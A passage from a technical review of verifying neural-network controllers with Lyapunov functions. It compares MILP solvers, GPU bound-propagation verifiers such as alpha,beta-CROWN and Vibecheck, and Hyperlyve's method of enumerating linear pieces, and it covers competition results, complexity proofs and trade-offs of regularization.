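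Replacing neurons with linear bounds causes a problem in a Lyapunov check, because V doesn't decrease at the equilibrium and so leaves no margin for approximation error. Take the controller −0.7·ReLU(x) + 0.7·ReLU(−x) on the interval from −1 to 1. If linear bounds replace both neurons, the control input at x = 0 can be anything from −0.35 to 0.35, so the next state can be 0.35 and V = |x| appears to rise. A verifier could use linear bounds in cells where V falls by a clear margin and keep binary variables near the equilibrium, where each stable neuron would still save one binary variable.

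### Branch and bound without a MILP solver

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that the best tools now combine branch and bound with linear bound propagation on graphics processors. These tools give an unstable neuron a pair of linear bounds instead of a binary variable. If the final bound is too loose, they split the problem by the neuron's on/off state or by cutting the input region in two. A stable neuron adds no error and needs no split on its state.

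Clip-and-Verify, the method of Zhou and colleagues, uses each bound to remove parts of a cell where the condition is already proved. Suppose bound propagation shows that the violation is at most 0.3 − 0.5x on a cell from 0 to 1. This bound is negative, and so proves the condition, only where x is above 0.6. The verifier can discard that part and continue with a cell from 0 to 0.6. A neuron that switches at x = 0.8 is now stable, and the bounds on later neurons get tighter.

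Clipping, which is included in the verifier α,β-CROWN, cuts both problem size and running time by more than half for neural Lyapunov functions, according to the verifier's developers in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Clipping makes neurons stable during the search, which is partly what a regularizer does beforehand, so the gains from the two may overlap.

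The certified training of Shi and colleagues doesn't use a MILP solver. For their drone with sensors, the final check went through 2.7 billion subproblems in 0.8 hours, almost a million per second. A MILP solver can't come close to that rate because it typically solves a linear program for each subproblem. Shi and colleagues' proof also covers the drone's physical equations, unlike the MILP proofs of Dai and colleagues.

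The solver accounts for only part of this speed. Shi and colleagues also trained the controller with the verifier's own bounds and started the verifier from the cells saved from training.

The image classifiers of Liu and colleagues also suggest that stable neurons help this kind of verifier, although their penalty narrowed the bounds too.

MILP is still competitive on small networks. Xu, Zhang and Du compared the MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues with β-CROWN, one of the methods behind α,β-CROWN, on six networks that classify digits. On five of them, the MILP verifier timed out on 20 to 34 of 100 images and β-CROWN on 42 to 55. β-CROWN timed out less often only on the largest network, which has nine layers of 200 neurons (41 images against 47). α,β-CROWN still uses a MILP formulation for some smaller networks. Most neural controllers in this literature are smaller than any of these classifiers,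 so the MILP results remain relevant even as general-purpose verifiers improve.

### Results on the Lyapunov benchmark

The competition's LSNC-ReLU benchmark, in which a neural controller stabilizes a 2D quadrotor, has six inputs and 275 parameters, while many of the competition's image classifiers have millions of parameters. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved all 80 problems, proving the Lyapunov conditions on 68 of the randomly chosen rings and finding counterexamples on the other 12. Kaulen and colleagues list no results for any other tool.

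In 2026, the benchmark moved into the main part of the competition, which requires votes from at least half of the teams. The time limits for its 80 problems totaled 0.6 hours, or 27 seconds each on average. α,β-CROWN won the main part with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points, and a new tool called Vibecheck came second with 2,279. These scores cover 24 benchmarks, most of them unrelated to control.

LSNC-ReLU is easier than a complete Lyapunov check in one respect, because a ring leaves out the states closest to the equilibrium. Its networks also come from Shi and colleagues' training method, which is designed to make verification easier. The networks are therefore part of the reason a ring can be solved within half a minute.

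Another control benchmark in the competition, cersyve, tests whether neural safety certificates hold over an entire bounded state space with two to six variables. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved all 12 problems, while the five other tools with results each solved between 3 and 11. The choice of verifier can therefore determine whether a proof succeeds for an existing network.

Verifiers may also improve quickly. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created the verifier Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Vibecheck combines several existing techniques, including MILP, with a new branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors.

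### Checking V one linear piece at a time

Yarbrough and colleagues first built Hyperlyve for networks with one hidden layer and extended it to deeper ones in November 2026. It uses neither binary variables nor approximations of V. Instead, it lists all the linear pieces of V and checks each one separately:

1. Find one linear piece of the first layer and the flat faces that bound it. Inside the verified region, each face marks where at least one neuron switches.
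2. Cross each face into the neighboring piece, and repeat until no new pieces appear.
3. Divide every piece in the same way using the next layer's neurons. Different pieces can go to different processor cores, because their subdivisions never overlap.
4. In each final piece, evaluate V at the corners. V is linear there, so if it is positive at every corner except the equilibrium, it is positive throughout the rest of the piece.
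5. Check that V decreases. The slope of V is constant in the piece, so only the dynamics vary. Compute an upper bound on the rate of change of V, and split further if the bound is too loose.

A neuron of V that is stable over the whole region never creates a face, so it adds no pieces. An unstable neuron may add a few pieces or thousands, depending on where it switches and how many other pieces its kink crosses.

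The time to list the pieces depends much more on their number than on the number of neurons. A network with 640 neurons and 236 pieces took 4.6 seconds, as did one with 24 neurons and 284 pieces. The network with the most pieces, 6.4 million, took about 16 minutes. Yarbrough and colleagues report a speedup of more than 150 times over competing tools. That figure comes from one aircraft collision-avoidance network, on which Hyperlyve took 8 seconds and two earlier tools took 350 and 1,212 seconds. On some of the smallest networks, an earlier tool was slightly faster.

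They also compared complete checks of valid Lyapunov functions. Hyperlyve ran on a 64-core CPU, while the other two verifiers had a GPU. α,β-CROWN also used clipping, which had made it substantially faster. The piece counts below come from a matching training experiment, so they are approximate for these checks.

| System | State variables | Neurons in V | Pieces | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
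|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 16 | 37 | 14.7 s | 6.9 s | 6.5 s |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 48 | 10,868 | 32.7 s | 8.4 s | 11.7 s |
| Robot arm with neural controller | 4 | 42 | 3,010 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 143.2 s |
| Epidemic model | 5 | 24 | 46 | 139.7 s | over 1 hour | 3.2 s |
| Epidemic model | 6 | 24 | 256 | 21.8 s | over 1 hour | 3.4 s |
| Epidemic model | 7 to 10 | 24 | 107 to 184 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 3.2 to 3.3 s |

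Hyperlyve takes about three seconds on the epidemic model whether the network has 46 or 256 pieces, so most of that time seems to be fixed overhead. A regularizer that halved the number of pieces would save almost no time there, but it could save much more on the robot arm, where each piece takes about 0.05 seconds. The Lorenz system has more than three times as many pieces as the robot arm but takes less than a tenth of the time, presumably because its dynamics are much simpler to bound. A penalty like the one in SEEV, which reduced the number of pieces on safety boundaries, would therefore be most useful for systems with complicated dynamics and networks with many pieces.

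Hyperlyve can also speed up training by returning a counterexample from every piece that fails. Early in training on the Lorenz system, Hyperlyve, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each found a counterexample in about two seconds, and Hyperlyve had found 221 counterexamples after twelve seconds. Late in training on the robot arm, only one piece still failed. Hyperlyve found the counterexample in 13 seconds and α,β-CROWN found it in 53 minutes, while Vibecheck ran out of time.

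These times don't carry over directly to the discrete-time checks in most of the MILP work. In continuous time, V's rate of change depends only on the piece containing the current state. In discrete time, the next state may be in a different piece, so a verifier would have to consider pairs of pieces. With 3,010 pieces there are about nine million pairs, although states in most pieces probably move to only a few others.

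The convergence proof also assumes smooth dynamics, and the tested neural controllers use tanh neurons, which are smooth. The assumption fails for a ReLU controller with unstable neurons or a clamp that reaches its limits. Hyperlyve also checks the conditions only on the verified region, so certifying part of the region of attraction still requires a suitable sublevel set of V.

### Where the worst case comes from

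Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking the positivity condition and checking the decrease condition are each co-NP-complete. Positivity is hard to check because the linear pieces of V are hard to find and there can be many of them. Stable neurons reduce both difficulties. Given the corners of all the pieces, positivity can be checked in polynomial time by evaluating V at each corner.

The proof for the decrease condition starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a quadratic function is zero or positive anywhere in a polyhedron. The proof uses a V whose slope is 1 along every axis on that polyhedron, and dynamics whose components add up to the quadratic function. V therefore fails to decrease exactly where the quadratic function is zero or positive.

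This construction needs only one linear piece of V, so checking that V decreases could be hard because of the dynamics even if every neuron were stable over the set. The verifier therefore needs good bounds on the dynamics or small cells.

When a MILP represents the whole closed loop exactly, a check with k binary variables takes at most 2ᵏ linear programs, so a small k guarantees a manageable worst case. No known solver guarantees this for every network, however well it performs on benchmarks. This is the strongest theoretical reason to keep changing the network as solvers improve.

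### Which gains carry over

The benefit of each change to the network depends on how the verifier works:

| Change to the network | MILP | Bound propagation with splitting | Listing the pieces of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron of V becomes stable | one binary variable fewer per copy where it is stable | no approximation and no split | fewer pieces |
| A neuron of V stays unstable but adds less relaxation error | tighter relaxation | tighter bounds | no direct gain |
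| A controller neuron becomes stable | one binary variable fewer | no approximation and no split | tighter bounds on the dynamics |
| A weight becomes zero | smaller linear programs | less arithmetic, if the software skips zeros | little direct gain |

Making neurons stable helps in every column, but it removes a binary variable only in a MILP, so speedups measured with MILP solvers don't predict speedups with other solvers. In Xu, Mozumder and colleagues' comparison, the best training method also changed with the verifier.

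The speedup most clearly specific to MILP comes from setting weights to zero without changing the number of unstable neurons. This nearly halved solve times in Xiao and colleagues' digit experiment. Weight pruning also made Guidotti and colleagues' bound-only verifier nine times faster, so a similar gain is possible without a MILP. But graphics processors usually multiply whole matrices, zeros included, so scattered zero weights may not speed them up much.

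Changing the solver leaves the controller unchanged, so its performance can't drop. This approach also works for networks that nobody can retrain. If a newer verifier finishes in seconds, there is little reason to add a regularizer that might weaken the controller. A train-and-verify loop may still benefit from the regularizer, since it repeats the check many times.

But a new solver can introduce errors. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, nnenum gave 58, and α,β-CROWN gave one. A wrong claim that the Lyapunov conditions hold would certify an unsafe controller. Regularizing a network may worsen the controller or make the proof fail, but it can't make a correct verifier accept a false proof.
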